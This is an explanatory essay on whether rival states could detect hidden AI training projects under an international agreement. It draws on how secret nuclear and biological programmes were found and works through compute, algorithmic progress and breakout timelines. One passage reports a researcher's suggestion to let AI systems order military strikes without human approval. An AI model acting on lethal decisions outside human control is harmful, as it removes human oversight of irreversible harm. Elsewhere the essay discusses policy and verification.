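A rival that has learned of a hidden programme may still not know how close the programme is to success, so the table separates knowledge that a programme exists from knowledge of its progress. It counts the Manhattan Project from 1942, the Soviet programme from when the treaty took effect in 1975, and the Natanz and Fordow plants from roughly when construction began.

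| Programme | When a rival learned that it existed | When a rival learned its rough scale | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Before the army took over | Within about three years | Spies, with missing papers as a further hint |
| Soviet biological weapons | Suspicion after 5 years, good evidence after 14 | After 14 to 17 years | Defectors |
| Iraqi enrichment | After about 9 years | After about 9 years | Defeat in war, then a defector and inspectors |
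| Natanz plant | After about 2 years | After 2 to 3 years | Opposition group, imagery and inspectors |
| Fordow plant | Within about 3 years | Within about 3 years | Intelligence agencies |

Scale was hardest to judge in the Soviet case, because the sites also did legitimate work. Outsiders could judge the scale of Natanz and Fordow more easily, because the size of the halls limited how many centrifuges they could hold. A data centre's cooling equipment and power supply similarly limit how many chips it can run, but a rival can use those limits only to judge sites it has found.

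Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, compared several countries' Cold War intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes. He reported on the politics website Good Authority that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and West and East German ones about half the time. The British and American record is better than the reputation of intelligence agencies suggests. Bollfrass thinks public inquiries distort that reputation because they examine failures.

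Since the 1960s, the agencies had underestimated programmes ten times as often as they had overestimated them, with Iraq in 2003 a major exception. Underestimates are the errors that would worry a rival under an inference-only rule. Accuracy also fell as programmes became larger and more complex, apparently because a large programme gives a rival more to misinterpret as well as more to notice. Programmes could also stay hidden from close allies. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes two historians who found that the United States discovered Israel's reactor complex at Dimona only in late 1960, more than five years after Israel had secretly committed itself to the project.

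Bollfrass found that assessments were less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though a foreign supply chain should be easier to follow. British and American agencies watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buy nuclear equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. This is a reason not to rely too much on chip sales records. The comparison is imperfect, because a centrifuge programme can buy ordinary metals and machine tools from hundreds of firms, while only a few factories make advanced AI chips.

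### Programmes that nobody found

The record includes only programmes that were discovered or admitted, so it probably understates how long secret programmes stay hidden. Suppose that many states started secret programmes fifteen years ago, and that each runs until it is discovered, with a 5% chance of discovery every year. By now rivals would have found slightly more than half of them, after an average of about six and a half years, and a historian might conclude that secret programmes usually stay hidden for about that long. The true average, including the programmes still to be found, would be about twenty years.

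Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have escaped notice altogether. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and a secret bomb provides neither. Of the ten states that most experts think have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Old secrets also come out when leaders or circumstances change. South Africa's government disclosed in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

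The first reason is weaker for AI. A state that had trained a much better model could use it secretly, for cyberattacks, weapons design or further AI research, and would lose much of the benefit if it told its rival. The second reason would still apply, but a change of government might take decades.

The strongest current safeguards are also nearly untested, according to Baker. They come from the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA developed after 1991. Under it, a state reports more of its activities, and inspectors can ask to see almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. Baker finds no known major failure of this system, but he also knows of no state that tried to build or operate a secret plant for producing nuclear material while under it. That may be because the protocol deters such attempts, because states planning them avoid signing it, or because inspectors have missed one.

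### Would a secret AI project be easier to find?

Nuclear and biological work leaves traces that can outlast the work. Inspectors following up tips about three suspected sites in Iran took swabs and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran struggled to explain. Early inspections in North Korea showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. At Sverdlovsk, tissue samples that local doctors had hidden from the authorities later helped prove that the victims had inhaled anthrax.

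A training run leaves no comparable evidence. The operator can delete the logs afterwards, and the chips look the same as before. The finished model fits on a few disks. A verifier that arrived a year late could find undeclared chips but might never learn what they had computed. The verifier would therefore have to find an AI project while it was running, whereas several of the nuclear discoveries came years later.

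While it is running, though, an AI project uses far more electricity than a modern enrichment plant. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges probably needed no more than a few megawatts. Even a hidden project of 70,000 H100s, the smallest in the staffing estimates, would draw about 98 megawatts, and only a few companies can make the chips it would need. In these respects an AI project is easier to find than a centrifuge plant, and far easier than a stock of finished bombs. The National Academies point out that a house-sized building could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons and need few staff.

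Finding a data centre is easier than working out what it is used for. Hardly any country has an innocent reason to bury centrifuges inside a mountain, as Iran did at Fordow, but every large economy has many data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states can use satellites and intelligence to learn broadly how a rival is investing in chips and power, but can't reliably learn in detail what the rival is computing. An undeclared data centre would therefore be more like a Biopreparat institute, which outsiders could see but not interpret, than like Fordow. A complete register of declared sites would help a great deal, because any large data centre missing from it would be a violation whatever it was doing.

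The comparison between nuclear programmes and AI is weakest on speed. Nuclear programmes took so long that a rival could discover one years after it began and still have time to act. If a hidden AI project needs twelve months and a rival needs five to respond, the rival has seven months to find it. The Manhattan Project is the only programme in the table that a rival clearly noticed that quickly. Routine international checks are slower still. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states that had both kinds of safeguards agreement, and Baker found similar numbers for the year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

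An agreement would probably work better if it began before AI systems were doing most AI research. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of AI Futures Project calls hidden projects "much more worrying" if the deal starts after AI has begun to speed up its own development. If a hidden project could finish in months, a verifier as good as the agencies that found Fordow might still discover it too late.

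### What verification researchers take from arms control

Baker thinks the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training are no worse than those arms control has already overcome, provided that engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. States that feared spying still told foreigners where their nuclear power plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of their missile bases. But his argument concerns what inspectors could verify once they had access to the chips. The worst failures he describes happened at places that inspectors didn't know about or had no right to enter.

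*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) looks more directly at undeclared data centres. Wasil, Reed and colleagues want warnings that are both early and reliable, a standard they trace to a 1946 American report on controlling atomic energy. They identify ten detection methods and give precedents from other fields for many of them. The US State Department, for example, checks before and after shipment that exported arms reach the approved buyer, and governments could do the same for chips. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its electricity use, and a verifier could compare a region's electricity use with its declared data centres. These precedents show that the methods are practical, but a government hiding a strategic project would try much harder to defeat them than an arms dealer would.

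They therefore recommend combining methods, so that one can catch what another misses. Natanz supports this, because the opposition group, satellite images and inspectors each gave separate evidence of the plant. But in 2002 several sources all wrongly indicated that Iraq had secret weapons programmes, partly because analysts who already believed this interpreted each new piece of evidence to fit.

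*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, including cases in which states broke the rules. Its lessons include the need for effective enforcement and for a way to adapt agreements to rapid technical change. In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues use past cooperation to consider the possibilities and limits of verification between the United States and China. They infer that verification could let the two countries work together on more AI risks, and they stress joint research on methods that both would trust. They present this as preparation for more capable systems, which may call for more ambitious measures. Their aim is more modest than proving that a rival has no hidden training project.

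Baker's account of why the original nuclear inspections ignored secret sites is the most useful warning for an inference-only rule. Historians say the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report such sites. The negotiators also thought that most countries could not build them without help, that no government would accept wide powers of search, and that inspectors had no good way to look. The first assumption failed in Iraq. The others grew weaker as technology spread and governments became used to inspections, but the agreements were hard to change because each state had to accept the stronger protocol separately.

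Each of the strongest nuclear systems replaced a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting early with an incomplete system for AI whose powers can grow. The improvement he describes took years, and the biggest step came after Iraq nearly succeeded in building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, now head of the IAEA, once said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". States had time to learn from Iraq because it lost a war before it had a bomb. Under an inference-only rule, the first serious failure might result in a finished model, so the two governments would need to agree on powers to search undeclared sites before the rule took effect.

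## How far could a hidden project get before it was found?

How far a hidden project gets depends on how many chips it has, how efficiently its training methods use them, and how good a model it starts from. Under an inference-only rule, the best lawful model stays the same, so even a slow hidden project would gain on it.

In the discussion of its scenario, AI Futures Project says that a secret project with 100,000 chips would bring little advantage under Plan A, where the open projects keep growing, but might bring a real advantage during a long shutdown of AI development.

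### What 500,000 chips could do

The hidden Chinese project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's 200 million at the start of 2029. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they work at 40% of their rated speed. A year's work then comes to

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^27 operations

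In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model Grok 4. The hidden project could do a run of that size about every 29 days. If a rival took three years to find it, as happened with Iran's plant at Fordow, the project would already have done the equivalent of 38 such runs.

The project would be small by the standards of 2029, though. AI Futures Project assumes that about half of the 200 million chips go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the hidden project has. If the last lawful model before a ban took 20 million chips three months to train, it used 5 million chip-years, and the hidden project's 500,000 chips would need ten years to repeat that with the same methods. The chips might not last that long. If they broke at a steady rate and were all gone after five years, they would deliver only 1.25 million chip-years.

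### The starting point

Under an inference-only rule, each state keeps its approved models, so a hidden project could copy the weights of its state's best model and continue training from there, without repeating the original training run.

This would help an American project more than a Chinese one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of AI Futures Project's plan, puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months, and its author is unsure whether the lead will grow or shrink. A Chinese project would start behind by whatever the lead was on the cut-off date, unless China stole the American weights.

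Theft is a serious possibility because approved models would stay in use for years. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that leaked weights would "greatly accelerate covert projects", but doesn't consider this necessarily fatal. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists as an open question whether anyone could tell early on that weight theft is preventable.

### How better algorithms shorten the wait

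Better training methods have the same effect as more chips. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given capability, a project can do with 500,000 chips what used to take a million. Researchers therefore speak of effective computing, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a project needs to close a gap of G in effective computing and its methods become r times as efficient each year, the time it needs is

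ln G / ln r

A hundredfold gap would take about 4.2 years to close at threefold yearly gains, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.7 years at sixteenfold. The threefold rate, which the MIRI draft also uses, is Epoch AI's estimate for language models released up to 2023. Scher's later, rougher comparison of models released between 2023 and 2025 gave sixteenfold or more. The sixfold rate is a middle case.

These rates reflect the combined work of thousands of researchers at companies that hired each other's staff and copied each other's ideas, not the work of a small, isolated team. The sixteenfold figure measures how fast cheap new models matched expensive older ones, and developers of cheap models can often learn from the outputs of stronger models. A hidden project trying to surpass the best models that existed when training stopped would have no stronger model to learn from.

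Many algorithmic improvements may also be useful only with more chips. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement claims, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a project that can't add chips would get only a small part of the recorded gains. Every experiment would also take chips away from its main training run.

On the other hand, the team could use approved AI models as research staff and start with every good idea developers had published but not yet tried. It also wouldn't need a regulator's permission.

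The forecasters expect slow progress in isolation. In the shutdown example, AI Futures Project imagines that the project with 100,000 chips makes its methods ten to a hundred times as efficient between 2030 and 2040, a gain of 26% to 58% a year, which is far below threefold. The table compares these rates. Its last column assumes that the rival has a 20% chance of finding the project in any year and needs five months to respond.

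| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close a tenfold gap | Time to close a hundredfold gap | Chance of finding the project in time (hundredfold gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 years | 20 years | 99% |
| 58% | 5 years | 10 years | 88% |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 57% |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 38% |
| Sixteenfold | 10 months | 1.7 years | 24% |

Intelligence work that is more than good enough for the top rows of the table is inadequate for the bottom rows. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the exact number of chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a project that tripled its chips from 500,000 to 1.5 million would save one year.

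### The claim that it would take more than a decade

AI Futures Project's best-known estimate is more reassuring. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage. It would do so through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up further research.

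In the branch with 500,000 chips, the pause takes full effect early in 2030, and the hidden project apparently reaches superintelligence only around 2044. In the version of the scenario with no agreement, companies racing in the open get there in 2031. One reader who worked through the branch found the delay hard to believe, and asked why the hidden project should need more than ten years for one year of work when it seemed to have only the "last mile" to finish.

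AI Futures Project replied that computing capacity is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has very little of it. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the group estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, a project with a tenth of the chips would take about five times as long, and one with 1/200 of the lawful developers' chips would take roughly 41 times as long. The group doesn't apply its estimate this way, and it may not hold for such small projects.

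| Hidden chips | If open developers were 12 months from the goal | If they were 3 months away | If they were 1 month away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 41 years | 10 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.5 million | 19 years | 4.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 3 million (1.5% of 200 million) | 12 years | 2.9 years | 1 year |

These figures leave out any algorithms that the project copies or invents, so the true times would probably be shorter. In the bottom row, a project with 1.5% of the chips could need more than a decade, but the other columns show how much this depends on signing early. If the two governments signed when open developers were a month from the goal instead of a year, the same project would need one year instead of twelve. Nobody at the signing would know how close open developers were, and therefore which column applied.

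A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the plan, raised a different difficulty. In AI 2027, the group's previous scenario, a fictional company uses 4 × 10^28 operations to reach Agent-5, a vastly superhuman system. A hidden project with 500,000 chips could do that many operations in a little over six years, and one with 1.5 million in about two. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fictional company also has far more capacity for experiments and for running its AI researchers. Still, it suggests "more than a decade" is not a safe lower limit.

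### Would published research help a cheat?

Plan A would have companies publish nearly all their research. Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so that outsiders can check what they are doing. Researchers on a hidden project could also read what the companies publish.

AI Futures Project gives this as one of the main reasons Plan A raises capability mostly by adding chips. A cheat can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. The group also expects companies to spend less on research they have to give away, and welcomes that. But a commenter reports that one of the plan's authors has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, not from publication alone.

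Another commenter doubts that regulators could manage it. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a harmless-looking paper about a training dataset. Its model then seems slightly cleverer than its rivals' models, though no standard test shows it. American officials have 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time they have spoken to their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. He concludes that such a system could at most halve the pace of progress. At half the pace, a hundredfold gap would take 8.4 years to close instead of 4.2.

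An inference-only rule would leave a hidden project less to copy, because nobody could lawfully run the large experiments that produce the most useful results. But small experiments would continue unless the rule also restricted research, as the MIRI draft does. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, it would rise about 59,000-fold in ten years, and a task that had needed 500,000 chips would need about nine. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once a dangerous AI can be trained on the hardware of a university department, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The claim that a hidden project would take more than a decade therefore assumes the agreement slows research.

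### Could somebody find a much cheaper method?

All these calculations assume steady improvement, but some critics expect a sudden jump. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a fundamentally more efficient way for machines to learn, one that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on big data centres would then achieve little, so he wants governments to restrict the spread of AI research as the United States restricts military radar technology. People who expect such a discovery often point to the human brain. One common but very uncertain estimate puts its computing power at about 10^15 operations a second, the same as a single H100.

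One commenter in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements which work with far less computing than the frontier have been rare, and would worry more if there were an argument that Plan A would greatly increase the effort going into such discoveries. Past rarity is decent evidence that these improvements will stay rare during a short agreement, but weaker evidence for an agreement meant to last decades. A ban on large training runs might even push talented researchers towards methods that need few chips.

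Secrecy wouldn't save the agreement if someone made the discovery. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, as the radar proposal suggests, both governments would learn of the method and each could run it secretly. An inference-only rule would then depend on each government being too afraid of the technology to use it. The critic largely agreed and said his aim was to gain time.

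### From a better model to a decisive advantage

A commenter who favours dismantling the chip industry argues that a state that secretly finished a better model would still have to turn it into factories, robots or weapons to win. He argues that satellites would detect these in a world with few chips or robots. He puts the chance that spies would find the project itself at over 70%, and expects the other powers to bomb it.

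An inference-only rule would leave the world more vulnerable, because enormous data centres would still be running approved models. A state could finish a better model on its hidden chips, expel the inspectors and load the model onto its declared chips. The hidden project would need only enough capacity to train the model, because the declared sites could run millions of copies.

### Open breakout

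A state could also openly leave the agreement, expel the inspectors and start training on its declared chips. A state with 50 million H100-equivalents would need less than four days to perform as many operations as a hidden project with 500,000 could perform in a year. It would first have to replace any high-speed cables that inspectors had removed, and it might have to gather a team.

Unlike a hidden project, an open breakout would be known to the rival on the first day, and the rival could restart its own training almost as soon as the violator did. That threat would deter a violator only if the two sides were fairly evenly matched. According to Forethought, the United States holds 80% of the world's computing capacity and China 8% before the agreement in Plan A. Forethought assumes that ten times the computing capacity brings five times the speed, so China would take five times as long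 as the United States to make the same progress, even if both restarted on the same day. Beijing might therefore fear an open American breakout more than a hidden American project, and better monitoring wouldn't help with that.

### The "dry tinder" problem

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that an open breakout from Plan A would become more dangerous each year the plan lasted. The plan holds back software improvements from about 2030, but the stock of chips keeps growing, by his estimate about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast, and work that would once have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and the same work would take less than a day.

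Unused software would pile up too. Companies would publish new algorithms and the participating governments would ban the dangerous ones, so a violator could adopt years of banned improvements at once. More companies and countries would have enough chips to try, and each would be tempted to move first because it knew the others could. Davidson thinks this hardly matters to somebody who already considers an intelligence explosion 99% likely to end in extinction, but it matters a great deal to somebody who thinks a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion.

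The speeds are probably exaggerated. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time however many chips there are. If researchers must wait a week to see the result of an attempt, more computing doesn't shorten the wait. Suppose that a tenth of a year's work can't be sped up. If the rest goes 25 times faster, the year's work takes about seven weeks instead of two, and if the rest goes 600 times faster, it still takes more than five. Even five weeks is very little time for a government to detect a violation, agree on what it means and respond.

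Plan A's answer is a threat that the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips on each side would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other. Davidson doubts that this would work:

- Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the violator could have copied its new model and methods to safety.
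- The violator might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or be ready to fly in troops to defend the buildings.
- The other government might decide not to strike, because it would lose its own data centres in return without catching up.

He worries most about the decision to strike. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage strikes on the violator. As the economy came to depend on AI, the strikes would also have to hit chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild. He suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems that would bomb without human approval. That would be hard to reconcile with the agreement on human involvement in military operations that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

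*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, while evidence of a dangerous AI project would come from experts who disagree. Governments would also fear that the other side might use the threat for unrelated reasons. China, for example, might calculate that it would gain if both sides lost their AI chips, because its economy depended on them less. In reply to the critique, Kokotajlo said that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than no deal.

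Evidence of a violation would be clearer under an inference-only rule, since any large training run would break it, and so would expelling the inspectors. But the rule as usually described doesn't limit the number of chips. If companies kept buying them to serve more users, the stock of chips that could be switched to training would grow just as it does under Plan A.

### Limiting the total stock of chips

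Davidson's preferred remedy is for governments to ban new chip factories and any increase in computing capacity, while letting AI improve slowly through software. He sees two drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that use more opaque methods, so it may be better to make progress by adding chips. Software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. He would reduce the leaks with tighter security and with algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on the specialised chips of lawful projects.

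Forethought's piece leans tentatively towards limiting chips. The strongest reason it gives is that this option is easier to reverse. Governments could later allow more chips if software turned out to be the greater danger, but they would find it very hard to destroy a huge build-up they had already allowed.

Neither drawback matters much under an inference-only rule, because states that aren't training new frontier models don't need more computing or better software for that work. A limit on chips would also help against both kinds of breakout. If the world's stock had stayed at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a hidden project with 150,000 of them could do about four training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. An open breakout would have a tenth of the computing it would have with a stock of 200 million. By the group's rule, it would take about five times as long, so a two-month breakout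 would take ten months. Users would lose out, because approved models could serve more of them only as fast as engineers made inference more efficient.

Some participants would go further. One would reduce the number of chips and factories and forbid research into more efficient chips, because even ordinary hardware progress, over several more decades, would make any later breakout much faster. Another would destroy the factories and the machines that equip them, and estimates that the industry would need 10 to 20 years to recover. AI Futures Project thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that the fewer chips the rest of the world has, the greater the advantage of a hidden 100,000.
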